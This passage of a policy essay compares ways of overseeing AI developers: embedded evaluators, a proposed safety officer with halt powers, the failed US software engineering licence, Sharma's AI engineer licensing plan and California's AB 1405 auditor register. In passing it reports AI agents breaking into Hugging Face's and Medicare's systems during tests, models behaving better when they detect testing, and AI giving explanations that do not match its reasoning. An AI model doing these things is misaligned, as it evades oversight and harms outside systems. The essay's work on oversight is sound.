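| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No, advises only | No special protection | Yes | None |
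| OpenAI's board safety committee | Can delay releases | Yes, as independent directors | Yes | None of its own |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | None |
| METR inside Anthropic | No | Anthropic can't veto findings | Not specified | None, but can publish |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | No | Partly, but OpenAI limits access | Not specified | None, but can publish |

Most of the AI companies' internal bodies can take concerns to top leadership, and the outside evaluators can take them to the public. Nobody in the table's last six rows has both the power to stop dangerous work and a duty to report it to a regulator. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to change its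 practices.

### How AI differs from biosafety

Biosafety officers enforce defined containment levels. An officer who finds a level 3 virus in a level 2 room knows something is wrong, even if a professor insists the virus is harmless. AI companies have tried to create similar levels. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, defined "AI Safety Levels" modelled loosely on biosafety levels, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now puts its notes on them in an appendix.

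Deciding which level a model belongs in is difficult. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) doubted that tests show much about how a model behaves outside them. Unlike a virus, a model may also be able to detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result.

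This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. The NIH Guidelines call risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process". Biologists start cautiously with new organisms, relax the precautions when they have data, and ask NIH when the rules don't cover an experiment. An AI officer could also enforce simple containment rules without knowing exactly how dangerous a model is. For example, an agent with its safeguards removed should have no route to the open internet, and someone should watch it while it runs.

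The lack of a powerful funder is a harder problem. Universities obey NIH largely because they need its money, and the government can even use that funding to close down a whole line of research. In July 2026 the White House restricted experiments that could make pathogens dangerously more harmful (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*), and potentially affected NIH projects remain on hold. No public funder could do this to frontier developers, because their money comes from investors and customers. They are like a private laboratory without NIH grants, which the Guidelines only encourage to comply.

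A government could refuse to buy AI systems from any company without a properly protected safety officer, although a company with enough private customers could do without the contracts. A law requiring companies to have such an officer would be more reliable, and it would not have to require licences for individual engineers. Insurers and investors might also insist on an officer, but competition would tempt them to accept one with weak protections.

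### An officer for AI companies

An AI company that wanted to combine the best features of these roles could appoint an officer with the authority to halt any training run, test or internal use of a model for 72 hours. Only the board's independent safety committee could overrule her sooner, and it would have to give written reasons. The same committee would appoint her, set her pay and approve any dismissal. If the company dismissed her, it would have to tell a regulator why. She would have no role in research or sales and could speak to any employee or outside evaluator without permission.

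The main objection is cost. Stopping a large training run for three days could waste millions of dollars, and an anxious officer might do it repeatedly. She could also be wrong about the danger, and a rival would benefit from the delay. But OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so companies already accept long delays once something has gone wrong. A short halt before an incident would usually be cheaper. The board committee could replace an officer who used the power badly, but not for an honest false alarm.

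Some people at AI companies may also worry that appointing a safety officer would encourage everyone else to stop thinking about safety. In biosafety, NIH addresses this reasonably by holding a project's lead scientist responsible for following the rules, whether or not the institution has an officer. An AI researcher who launches an unmonitored agent should likewise be accountable for it, even if the safety officer failed to notice.

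## The attempt to license software engineers

A safety officer gets her authority from her employer or from a rule her employer has to follow. A licensed engineer has some authority independent of her employer, because certain work can't go ahead without her signature and a state board decides whether she may sign. American engineers tried for about twenty years to extend this arrangement to software, but hardly anyone took the software engineering exam they eventually offered.

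### How an engineering licence works

Each American state licenses its own professional engineers, or PEs. Knight and Leveson (2002), in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, describe the usual steps:

1. The candidate earns a four-year engineering degree from a programme that ABET, the American accreditation body, has approved.
2. She passes an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals of engineering, usually in her last year at university. It includes chemistry, thermodynamics and fluid mechanics.
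3. She gains four years of acceptable experience, typically under a licensed engineer.
4. She passes a second exam, on the principles and practice of engineering in her field.
5. Other professional engineers recommend her in writing, and the state board grants the licence.

Suppose 40 people design a road bridge. The state will accept the drawings only if a professional engineer has put her seal on them. She may seal them only if she was in responsible charge, meaning she personally directed and supervised the work. The other 39 need no licence. If the bridge is unsafe, the state board can fine her or take away her licence, and injured people can sue her, even if a colleague did the calculations.

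In most states an engineering licence doesn't specify a field. A licensed electrical engineer has to judge for herself whether she is competent to design a bridge, though the licensing board can punish her if she takes on work beyond her ability.

Most American engineers never need a licence. The law usually requires one only for people who sell engineering services directly to the public, or who approve designs that a state agency has to check. Nearly all states exempt engineers who work for a company, though the scope of this "industrial exemption" varies. In 2001, about 40 percent of civil engineers had a licence, compared with only 10 percent of electrical engineers.

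A reasonable defence of the exemption is that a manufacturer can tell whether an engineer is any good, while a family hiring one to inspect its house can't easily do so. *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (2002) makes this argument about software, pointing out that the corporations that hire independent developers can tell "professionals and charlatans" apart.

This is a good argument if a licence only proves competence. But a licensed engineer can also lose her licence for approving unsafe work, which gives her a reason to refuse, and her employer has to take that reason seriously. The exemption leaves most in-house engineers without that reason, although their employers have the most power over them.

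### Texas and the dispute between ACM and IEEE

In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers became the first to recognise software engineering as a licensable field. *Finally, a PE Path for Software Engineers* (Wittliff, 2012) reports that the board licensed Donald Bagert first, then more than 60 others based on their experience. No software exam existed yet, so the board asked ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help define one.

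ACM and the IEEE Computer Society had worked together since 1993 on making software engineering a profession, but they disagreed about licensing. ACM's Council voted against it in May 1999. In June 2000 ACM withdrew from the societies' joint committee, which it thought had become too concerned with licences. The IEEE Computer Society kept supporting licensing and later helped create the exam.

*Not Now, Not Like This*, a column published in early 2000, gives the Council's reasons. The Texas board had told ACM's advisers that it wanted to protect the public, so the advisers asked whether any test could show that a person would never write dangerous software. They concluded that nobody knew how to design one. Structural engineers can check a design against a building code, but programmers had no equivalent. The Texas scheme also covered consultants but not the employees who wrote most safety-critical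 software. The Council feared that if ACM took part, people would think the profession knew how to guarantee safety when it didn't.

ACM also asked a task force chaired by Knight and Leveson to study software whose failure could kill people. The task force unanimously rejected licensing under the existing engineering system. Knight and Leveson thought the fundamentals exam would take time away from computer science for subjects programmers rarely need, such as fluid mechanics. They also doubted that the second exam could measure what mattered. The exams now used only multiple-choice questions with one demonstrably correct answer, because candidates had legally challenged subjectively graded ones. Such questions cannot easily test whether someone can design safe control software for a radiotherapy machine.

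A more basic problem was that the field had no agreed body of knowledge for safety-critical software. An IEEE committee was trying to write down what every software engineer should know, but it had deliberately left out the special skills that safety-critical systems need. Researchers had also done little to test which techniques worked. Passing the exam might therefore have shown that someone knew some common methods, but not that those methods made software safer.

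Knight and Leveson also asked which of the people involved in a software project, from those who write the requirements to those who test the code, would need a licence. This objection seems weaker, because they had themselves explained that only the person who authorises a design needs one. It is harder to say whether anyone can honestly take responsible charge of a program with millions of lines, any of which might contain a fatal mistake.

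### The supporters' reply

Dennis Frailey, who had advised the Texas board, thought many critics were asking too much of licensing, since university degrees and medical licences don't guarantee anything either. But medical licensing "certainly improves the odds", he wrote in *Licensing Software Engineers* (1999). He also expected licensing to help the field mature by forcing people to define and organise what they knew. If computing experts refused to help, he thought, politicians and other professions would write the rules without them.

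Frailey's first point answers the Council's demand for a test that assures safety, since no profession has one. It doesn't fully answer Knight and Leveson, who doubted that this particular exam would improve the odds of safety at all. They also wanted agreed knowledge before licences, while Frailey, in his second point, hoped that work on licences would help produce the agreement. Either order is plausible, and medicine began licensing doctors when much medical knowledge was wrong.

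Frailey also disagreed with Knight and Leveson about lawsuits. American courts had refused to hold software engineers liable for malpractice, partly because no licensed profession existed to set the standard. Frailey welcomed a standard that injured customers could use in court and good engineers could use to defend themselves. Knight and Leveson feared that juries and insurers would end up deciding what counted as good engineering, because the profession hadn't decided yet. They mentioned malpractice premiums of up to $50,000 a year in some professions.

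### The national exam

In 2006 Texas stopped granting licences on experience alone. Software engineers then had to pass an exam in another field, which effectively closed this route to a licence, according to NCEES, the organisation that writes the exams. In 2007 NSPE, the Texas board, the IEEE Computer Society and IEEE-USA started working together on a national exam. Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton (2012) date their consortium to 2008 in *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure*.

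NCEES approved the plan in August 2009, after ten state boards sent letters of support. In an IEEE Computer Society survey, two-thirds of the software engineers employed in industry favoured a licensing exam. But the Society itself supported licensing, and respondents who favoured an exam may not have intended to take it.

To decide what the exam should cover, the organisers sent a questionnaire to 4,386 working email addresses and received 323 replies, or about 7 percent. The respondents, a fifth of whom were already licensed engineers, rated 44 of 48 areas of knowledge important enough to include. Laplante and colleagues admit that opponents of licensing may have ignored the survey. The replies suggest that the field agreed on more than its critics thought, though it is much harder to agree on how much testing makes a program safe than on whether testing is important.

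The finished exam had 80 multiple-choice questions, 12 of them on safety, security and privacy. Survey respondents had wanted slightly less coverage of these subjects. Twelve questions seems low for an exam meant to protect the public, though questions on design and testing also bear on safety.

Wittliff, then NSPE's president, expected the exam to give "thousands of software engineers" a path to a licence. Twelve people took it in April 2013, and six passed. NCEES counted 81 candidates over the first five annual sittings, in a country with more than a million software developers. NCEES has to review any exam that draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. In February 2018 its board decided to end the software exam after April 2019.

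### Why so few people took it

The simplest explanation is that almost nobody needed the licence. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) quotes Tim Miller, who ran NCEES's exams, as saying that "it's tough to get people to take the exam" if state boards don't regulate the work. Ten boards had promised to support an exam, but that promise required little of them. Laplante and colleagues expected those boards' states to require licences from 2013, but noted that outside Texas the necessary laws had "yet to be written". Supporters later claimed that about 40 states required some software engineers to have a licence, because general engineering laws cover work that can endanger the public. If so, few boards enforced the requirement.

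Parnas (2021), in *Software Engineering*, calls the missing element "demand-side legislation", meaning laws that reserve certain products or services for licensed people. Without such laws, he argues, progress on licensing software developers hardly matters.

The industrial exemption made the problem worse, because even a state that enforced its licensing law would have reached mainly consultants and small firms. Wittliff reports that companies resisted licensing and that the consortium never intended to change the exemption. Leaving it in place probably made the exam easier to launch, but it also excused most potential candidates from taking it.

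The exemption can't be the whole explanation. Most chemical engineers also work for companies, yet 317 people took the chemical engineering exam for the first time in 2017, compared with 15 for software. Even naval architecture and marine engineering, a tiny field, had 55 first-time takers. In those fields some employers and clients valued a licence that the law didn't require. Software employers had long hired people without one, and many good programmers had no engineering degree. In 2002 the Rice professors said no student had ever asked them about licensing, and former students found it "basically invisible" in the Texas software industry.

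Employers may have been hostile as well as indifferent. Parnas thinks some dislike that licensed engineers are supposed to put public safety before profit, since people who think their only job is to please their employer are easier to manage. This would explain some of the companies' resistance, but this motive is hard to separate from ordinary dislike of cost and paperwork.

The fundamentals exam deterred others. Aaron Collins, who served on IEEE-USA's licensing committee, writes that many competent software engineers had backgrounds that didn't prepare them for it. Those who can pass it still have a route to a licence through the computer engineering exam, which Collins recommends. But Miller noted that few people with software engineering degrees were taking the fundamentals exam either, which suggests that difficulty wasn't the main obstacle.

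Parnas also blames the failure to agree on what a software engineer must be able to do. He thinks a list of abilities would work better than a list of facts, because much of what programmers know becomes outdated within a few years. The disagreement probably explains why nobody created demand for licences. Neither a legislator who wanted to require them nor an employer could show that licensed engineers wrote safer software. The disagreement doesn't directly explain why so few people took the exam, since NCEES managed to write one and people will take a mediocre exam if the law requires it.

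Supporters can fairly object that the trial was too short. A student who started university in autumn 2013, after the first sitting, would normally have finished her degree in 2017 and her four years of work in 2021, two years after the exam ended. NCEES therefore never saw how many candidates would come forward once students could plan their education around the licence. However, few software graduates took the fundamentals exam, so NCEES had little reason to expect many more candidates.

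### Canada's protected title

Canada protects the title "engineer". Engineers Canada, the national organisation for the country's engineering regulators, says that anyone who claims to be an engineer needs a licence. An American company can usually avoid licensing by employing its engineers directly, but in Canada the job title alone can require a licence.

Technology companies used the title "software engineer" anyway, as their competitors abroad did. In December 2021 Alberta's regulator, the Association of Professional Engineers and Geoscientists of Alberta (APEGA), sued Jobber, a software company in Edmonton. The Logic's *Everything is on the table* reports that Jobber's chief executive talked about leaving the province. APEGA also pursued Getty Images, which operated in Alberta as iStock. The two companies had many "software engineers" but only three employees with permits to practise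 engineering.

Alberta's government sided with the companies, announcing on 6 November 2023 that it would let unlicensed people use the title "software engineer". Three days later, Justice John Little refused APEGA's request for an injunction. Mondaq's *Software Engineer an Industry Norm or a Professional Designation* explains that he thought the employees were following industry norms and weren't practising engineering. APEGA had said the injunction would protect the public, but the government said the ruling supported its view that the title didn't affect safety.

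Engineers Canada disagreed, arguing in *Canada's engineering regulators united in opposition to Alberta's Bill 7* (2023) that unlicensed use of the title undermines public trust and that the public should be able to hold the designers of critical technology to a code of conduct.

The amendment took effect on 7 December, and APEGA appealed the ruling the next day. In 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal because the new law had already settled the matter (Mondaq's *Eye on Regulation*). APEGA (2024) took some comfort from the court's statement that parts of the original ruling set no precedent. The amendment exempts only the title "software engineer", and "Professional Engineer" remains reserved for licensed people. It also doesn't give anyone the right to practise engineering, according to CBA Alberta's *Bill 7*.

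Ontario still enforces the older rule. Its regulator sent a cease-and-desist letter to the technology company Secoda, and the company's founder then asked the province's premier to follow Alberta's example.

Both sides had a reasonable point about the title. A patient who learns that an "engineer" designed her heart monitor may assume that someone checked his competence. But a company that loses a case over the title can rename its staff "software developers" and have them write the same code. A protected title lets the public identify who has a licence, but it doesn't require anyone to hire licensed people. Engineers Canada seems to recognise this, as it has asked the federal government to use "demand-side legislation" that would reserve software engineering work for licensed people. Canada's experience supports Parnas's explanation, because decades of title protection did not make companies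 want licensed software engineers.

### Which explanations apply to AI

A voluntary licence for AI safety practitioners would probably attract few people, because no law requires a qualified individual to sign anything before a company releases a model. A legislature could change that by reserving some of the work for licensed people, as in the proposal Schneier describes in *Licensing AI Engineers*.

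The industrial exemption would matter even more for AI than it did for software. A licensing law copied from the engineering statutes would exempt nearly everyone who builds or tests models at a frontier developer. It might still cover independent evaluators who sell their services, so the burden would fall on the people with the least control over a release.

Lack of agreed knowledge is also a bigger problem in AI safety than in software engineering, and the field changes faster. NCEES first gave the software exam about three years and eight months after approving it. On that schedule, an AI safety exam approved in August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, would have first been given in April 2026. An exam could still test some lasting skills, such as calculating how likely a short test is to miss a rare failure, but it would be hard to write a question about whether a model that passes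 the test is safe to release.

Employer indifference might be easier to overcome in AI safety, where practitioners have far fewer employers to choose from than the thousands open to software engineers. If the frontier developers preferred applicants with a particular credential, people would quickly try to get it. However, the companies might not want to encourage a credential that obliges staff to put the public first, for the reason Parnas gives. The fundamentals exam need not be an obstacle, since a new licensing body wouldn't have to test candidates on thermodynamics.

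Some of the benefits of responsible charge might be available without a licence. In *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, Warden (2026) wants each software project to have one owner, usually its technical lead, who can veto decisions that affect safety. He also suggests that the profession set up voluntary accreditation, perhaps through ACM. Knight and Leveson warned that the industry had largely ignored earlier software certifications, which is a reason to doubt that accreditation would achieve much. But a named owner would at least make clear who approved a release.

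The owner's veto would still depend on her employer, which could replace her with someone more willing to approve the work. A company that needs a licensed engineer's seal can also try to replace an engineer who refuses, but the replacement must be licensed too and could lose that licence for approving unsafe work.

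## Proposals to license AI engineers

In a 2025 article in the *Washington University Law Review*, Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes that anyone who builds commercial AI products should need a federal licence. The threat of losing a licence matters to engineers only if they need one to work, as they would under her proposal.

### Sharma's plan

Under Sharma's plan, an AI engineer would study at an accredited university, prove her competence, and follow binding technical and ethical standards. Her degree would have to cover safety, security and ethics, which few AI programmes require today. Academic researchers and open-source volunteers wouldn't need a licence because their work wouldn't count as professional practice, just as a doctor's laboratory research doesn't count as practising medicine.

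A federal licensing board would decide what counts as AI engineering. Sharma thinks training a model must count, but she leaves the board to decide whether compiling the training data or testing the finished model also counts. An evaluator at a frontier developer therefore might or might not need a licence. The board could also create several tiers of licence, much as nurse practitioners now do some work that only doctors used to do.

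The board and the professional associations would write the standards. Sharma would model them on the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on that manual, reviewing research, testing draft standards in the field and inviting public criticism. She calls existing AI standards, including ACM's code, "threadbare" by comparison.

Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to a disciplinary tribunal, which could fine her, order her to retrain, limit her work, or suspend or revoke her licence. Sharma worries that engineers would be too lenient with one another. She suggests that non-practitioners should hold half the seats on the board, and that a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the standards.

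People injured by an AI product could also sue the engineer for malpractice. The jury would decide whether the engineer followed the profession's accepted practices, which other experts would describe in court, rather than whether she took reasonable care, as in an ordinary negligence case. An engineer who followed a respectable minority view would not be liable. She couldn't use a contract to escape liability to third parties, but her employer would probably pay for her insurance, as hospitals do for doctors.

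Large AI projects involve many people, so Sharma wants whoever gives final approval to be responsible for all the work on the project. She cites as precedent the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers found that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for every structural element in it, including those that other people designed.

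Licensing is supposed to give engineers power over their employers. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them badly. If the profession banned engineers from publishing the weights of highly capable models, Meta couldn't make its staff do it. Engineers could also cite their professional duties when they wanted to share safety information with people at other companies. And because the licence would belong to the engineer, she could leave and start a rival firm with a credential that investors recognised.

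### The premises behind it

Sharma's argument can be reconstructed as five premises:

1. Much of the harm from AI comes from bad engineering decisions.
2. Markets, regulators and courts can't correct those decisions on their own.
3. AI engineers know enough, or could soon learn enough, to write useful standards.
4. An engineer who could lose her licence would follow the standards even when her employer objected.
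5. The benefits would outweigh the costs of keeping unlicensed people out.

Sharma's best evidence for the first premise comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. Companies and researchers built hundreds of AI tools to diagnose the disease or predict its course, and hospitals used some of them. One review examined 62 models that read chest scans and found none fit for clinical use, largely because of elementary mistakes in training or testing. A competent licensed engineer might well have refused to approve such tools. But the premise is weaker for frontier models, because training can only teach engineers known methods, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable model is safe.

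The second premise is partly right. An article in Lawfare points out that frontier developers already owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, and may have to pay for physical harm or property damage if they are negligent. But Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* notes that lawyers have struggled to build negligence cases against software developers because it is hard to say what care a developer should take. California has also shown since then, with SB 53, that a government can regulate frontier developers. However, the law requires each large developer to write its own safety framework, which somewhat supports Sharma's view that legislators can't write technical standards themselves.

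Critics of the third premise say there is nothing to examine people on, because building AI is an art. Sharma replies that doctors, accountants and lawyers also call their work an art, and that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. A profession can ban the worst practices without having solved everything. This reply works well for practices that nearly everyone condemns, such as testing a model on its training data. It works less well for the question that matters most at a frontier developer, which is whether a particular model is safe to release. Doctors can test a drug they don't understand by giving it to 10,000 people and counting how many recover, but nobody can run a comparable trial to find out whether a model will cause a catastrophe.

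The fourth premise is the most attractive part of the plan because it would give legal force to the agreement among practitioners that Davis describes. But it would work only if engineers faced a real risk of losing their licences, and Sharma concedes that American medical boards are short of staff and money and tolerate poor care. If a licensing board rarely punished anyone, employers could still pressure engineers into approving models. Suppose an engineer is certain to lose her job if she refuses to approve a model, but has a 1 percent chance of losing her licence if she approves it. If she thinks only of herself, she will refuse only if losing her licence would be more than 100 times as bad as losing her job.

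The fifth premise depends on evidence from other occupations, and most of that evidence is unfavourable.

### What licensing does to quality, prices and entry

Sharma admits that some licences are hard to defend. For example, American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But she argues that critics haven't produced enough evidence to justify abolishing licensing in general.

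Economists have studied occupational licensing extensively. A 2015 White House report, *Occupational Licensing*, reviewed the research and found that stricter licensing usually went with prices 3 to 16 percent higher, while quality improved in only 2 of 12 studies. *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, a later study by Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, examined an online platform for home improvements. Where licensing rules were stricter, customers paid more and had fewer tradespeople to choose from, but were no more satisfied.

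Licensing also keeps people out of occupations. Blair and Chung (2019) compared neighbouring areas across state borders where only one state licensed an occupation, and estimated that licensing reduced the number of workers by 17 to 27 percent. Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, found that consumers valued licensed workers more highly, but not by enough to offset the higher prices, and estimated that licensing reduced the combined welfare of workers and consumers.

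The best-known exception is midwifery, which some American states and cities began to license early in the twentieth century. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, by Anderson, Brown and colleagues, compared places that introduced licensing at different times and estimated that it reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7 percent.

Midwifery is probably a better comparison than home improvement, because mistakes could kill people and many midwives had no training. But there was a clear body of knowledge to teach midwives, such as how to prevent infection. The studies of ordinary trades measure what customers experience, but the worst harms from AI would fall mostly on people who aren't customers. A licence that prevented one disaster in 30 years could be enormously valuable without affecting customer ratings. This possibility is a reason not to dismiss licensing, but it isn't evidence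 that licensing would prevent the disaster.

Licensing's effect on entry could be particularly harmful in AI safety. If requiring a licence to test models shrank a field of 1,000 people by a fifth, 200 fewer people would be looking for dangers.

### Would courts treat AI developers as professionals?

Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, argues that courts apply malpractice rules to an occupation if its members have to rely on judgment because the science is uncertain, if bad outcomes are therefore unavoidable, and if society needs the service anyway. Doctors meet all three conditions. A surgeon can do everything right and the patient may still die, and a jury that saw only the death might blame the surgeon unfairly.

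Choi argued in 2020 that software developers meet the conditions too. He is less sure about people who build AI models. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) describes them as choosing from a fairly narrow set of designs and settings that have worked before, after which the training process produces the model automatically. Experts may therefore come to agree on good methods, in which case courts could apply ordinary negligence. He also thought society could still manage without AI services. For now he prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes, however careful the developer was. American lawyers took a similar view of flying in 1938, partly because aeroplanes were not yet a common or essential form of transport.

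His description fits the routine parts of training better than it fits safety work. Deciding whether a model behaved well in a test because it is safe or because it recognised the test takes the kind of uncertain judgment he associates with professions. AI may also soon meet the third condition, as hospitals, banks and governments come to depend on it.

Sharma and Choi disagree about how much a licence matters in court. Sharma expects judges to refuse malpractice treatment to any occupation without a formal licence. Choi thinks a licence is neither necessary nor sufficient for that treatment, and points out that courts first applied malpractice rules to doctors when medical education was still in disarray. If Choi is right, courts might continue to judge AI engineers by ordinary negligence even if Congress licensed them.

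Ordinary negligence might protect the public better than the malpractice rule. Suppose every frontier developer checks for a rare failure with 50 test runs, and someone dies because of a failure that 300 runs would probably have found. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that under ordinary negligence, following industry standards is no defence if the whole industry is careless, so a jury could find that 50 runs was too few. Under the malpractice rule, the jury would compare the evaluator with her peers, who also used 50 runs, and the evaluator would probably win. Sharma presents this rule as a protection for careful engineers. It would protect them, but in a field where a handful of companies set the custom, it could also protect those companies' bad practices. The binding standards Sharma proposes would fix this problem only after they were written.

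No lawsuit of either kind can begin until someone suffers an actual injury. If the evaluator ran 50 tests, signed a report implying 300, and nothing went wrong, nobody could sue her, but a licensing board could still discipline her. This is probably the strongest reason to want a licence as well as liability, because so much of safety work is prevention.

### NSPE's position

In its position statement, NSPE also asks that individuals who "design, develop, deploy, or oversee" AI systems with a direct impact on public safety meet the same standards as licensed engineers. It adds that upgrades should get the same care as the original launch, which is sensible for products that change every few weeks.

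NSPE's wording covers fewer products than Sharma's plan, which would include a commercial chatbot that writes birthday cards. But it may cover more people, because it includes those who oversee AI, while Sharma starts with those who build it. For example, NSPE's wording could cover an executive who decides when to release a model.

The phrase "direct impact" could exclude frontier models. NSPE mentions energy, water, healthcare and transport, where an AI system might open a valve or steer a lorry. A general model usually causes harm through how someone uses it, or through an unexpected action such as breaking into a server. Until such harm occurred, a developer could argue that any effect on public safety was indirect.

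NSPE had earlier proposed that a named person should have the power to approve or reject an AI project. This is easier to put into practice than licensing whole teams, because a company would need only a few such people. The role resembles responsible charge in ordinary engineering.

NSPE's members already hold engineering licences and would benefit if the law required more people to have them. The society also once defended a ban on price competition as a safety measure, so some suspicion of its motives is fair.

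### California's register of AI auditors

No American government has adopted Sharma's plan or NSPE's. The closest measure is California's AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, but it regulates the people who check AI systems rather than those who build them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, said that industry could not be expected to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

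As enacted, California's AB 1405 applies to any person or firm that assesses an AI system on behalf of a third party (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. A covered audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with California law. An audit of whether a developer follows its safety framework under SB 53 would presumably count.

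This is a licence in the strict sense, because it will be illegal to do the work without it, but in practice it is closer to registering a business than to licensing a doctor. An auditor doesn't have to pass an exam or hold a degree. It gives the state its business details, a list of any certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and its standard operating procedure, from which it may remove trade secrets. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

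The rules on independence are stricter. An auditor may charge a reasonable fee but may not have any other interest that would be expected to impair its judgment. It may not audit its own work, or assign someone who was materially responsible for the same matter at the company within the past 12 months. Accenture's AI business Faculty, which shares a joint business group with Anthropic, might struggle to meet these rules if it audited Anthropic's compliance. Nobody working on an audit may negotiate for a job with the company until the audit ends. They may do so immediately afterwards, because legislators removed a rule in an earlier version that would have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months.

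An auditor must sign and date a report that describes its findings, how the company could fix any deficiency, and any material gaps in the auditor's access. If OpenAI withheld internal messages that an auditor needed, the auditor would have to disclose that in the report. However, the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the auditor to send it to the state, even if the company ignores a serious problem. Financial auditors have had such a duty for decades under section 10A.

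AB 1405 also forbids auditors from punishing employees who report the auditor's own violations. This closes a small part of a gap in whistleblower law. The bill would protect a researcher at an evaluation firm who reported that her firm had faked an audit, but not one who reported that the developer's model was dangerous.

If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer it to the Attorney General, after giving it a chance to correct or contest the violation. Licensed accountants can mostly follow their own profession's rules instead, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates them. They will be the only auditors in the scheme who must answer to a professional board.

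It isn't clear how much work registered auditors will have. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that California doesn't require AI companies to have an audit. A companion law, SB 813, lets auditors with proven expertise apply for a higher, voluntary status. It also makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from a model, which gives companies some reason to pay for one. Software engineers had no comparable incentive when their exam opened. On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to speed up implementation of both laws, so the register should open in 2027. He also asked for recommendations on placing approved auditors inside frontier developers.

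The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal, its representative told legislators that there are no objective standards for judging AI auditors, and that a register without them would create distrust. Her objection had merit, since the enacted law requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The best reply is that auditors must now disclose which standards they use, and that letting customers and researchers compare those standards is more likely to produce agreement on them than waiting.

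Cost could be a more practical problem. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimated cost of $5 million to $10 million a year for the 2025 version of the bill. Registration fees can't exceed the cost of running the scheme, but if they covered all of it and only 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but it would be a significant expense for a nonprofit that refuses money from developers.

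### Responsible charge when AI writes the code

Responsible charge, under which one engineer answers for work she directed, has become harder to apply to AI since Sharma wrote, because AI now writes most of the code at some developers. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. The figure is self-reported and doesn't measure how many of the decisions Claude made. It still raises the question of what an engineer would be certifying.

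Suppose a team of engineers writes 10,000 lines of code a week, then starts using AI to write another 40,000, or 80 percent of the new total. If an engineer can carefully review 250 lines an hour, checking all 50,000 lines takes 200 hours, or the full working week of five people. One licensed engineer can't do it, and she will be tempted to let another AI system do the checking. If both systems came from the same developer, they may overlook the same mistakes.

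Engineers have always relied on work they didn't do themselves. An engineer who seals a bridge design hasn't repeated every calculation, but she can ask a junior colleague why he chose a certain beam, and he could lose his reputation and job over bad work. An AI system can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached the result, and it holds no licence that could be revoked.

This difficulty existed for trained models before AI wrote code. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that the training process sets automatically. Nobody can read those numbers the way an engineer reads a drawing, so anyone who approved a model was always approving the process that produced it.

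Responsible charge could still apply if the law defined it as the licensed engineer personally deciding what the AI agents may access, which tests the result must pass, which changes a person has to read line by line, and what would stop the release. She would be at fault if she let agents change the monitoring software without review, but not for every bug in 50,000 lines of code. She would take on less responsibility than a bridge engineer does by sealing a design, and the public should know that. This is still better than having her sign as if she had read everything.

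### Relocation, incumbents, open research and executives

Companies might move to avoid licensing. Jobber's chief executive talked about leaving Alberta over a dispute about a job title, and a frontier developer would have much more at stake. A government can reduce the incentive to move by requiring a licensed person to approve any model offered to American customers, wherever the company trained it. But a company could still train models and run agents in a country without such a rule, and those agents could break into servers in other countries.

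Licences could also protect the companies that already dominate AI. A large developer can afford to train staff for an exam and insure them, but a five-person startup may not be able to. Sharma thinks personal licences would help newcomers because engineers could take their credentials with them. That seems optimistic, since investors already know who the good engineers are. She also relies on antitrust law to stop a licensing board from shutting out competitors. The Supreme Court has allowed antitrust suits against state boards run by practitioners, but Sharma wants a federal board, and federal antitrust law generally doesn't apply to federal agencies. Her proposal to give half the board's seats to non-practitioners would be a more dependable safeguard.

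Sharma tries to spare open research by licensing only commercial work. This protects students and volunteers, but the exemption is too wide. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's and Medicare's systems during internal tests. The company could have described those tests as research, and the engineers running them might not have needed a licence. A better exemption would depend on what a system can do and what it can access. A student training a small model on her own computer would stay exempt, but a team running powerful agents that might be able to reach the internet would need a licence, whatever it called the work.

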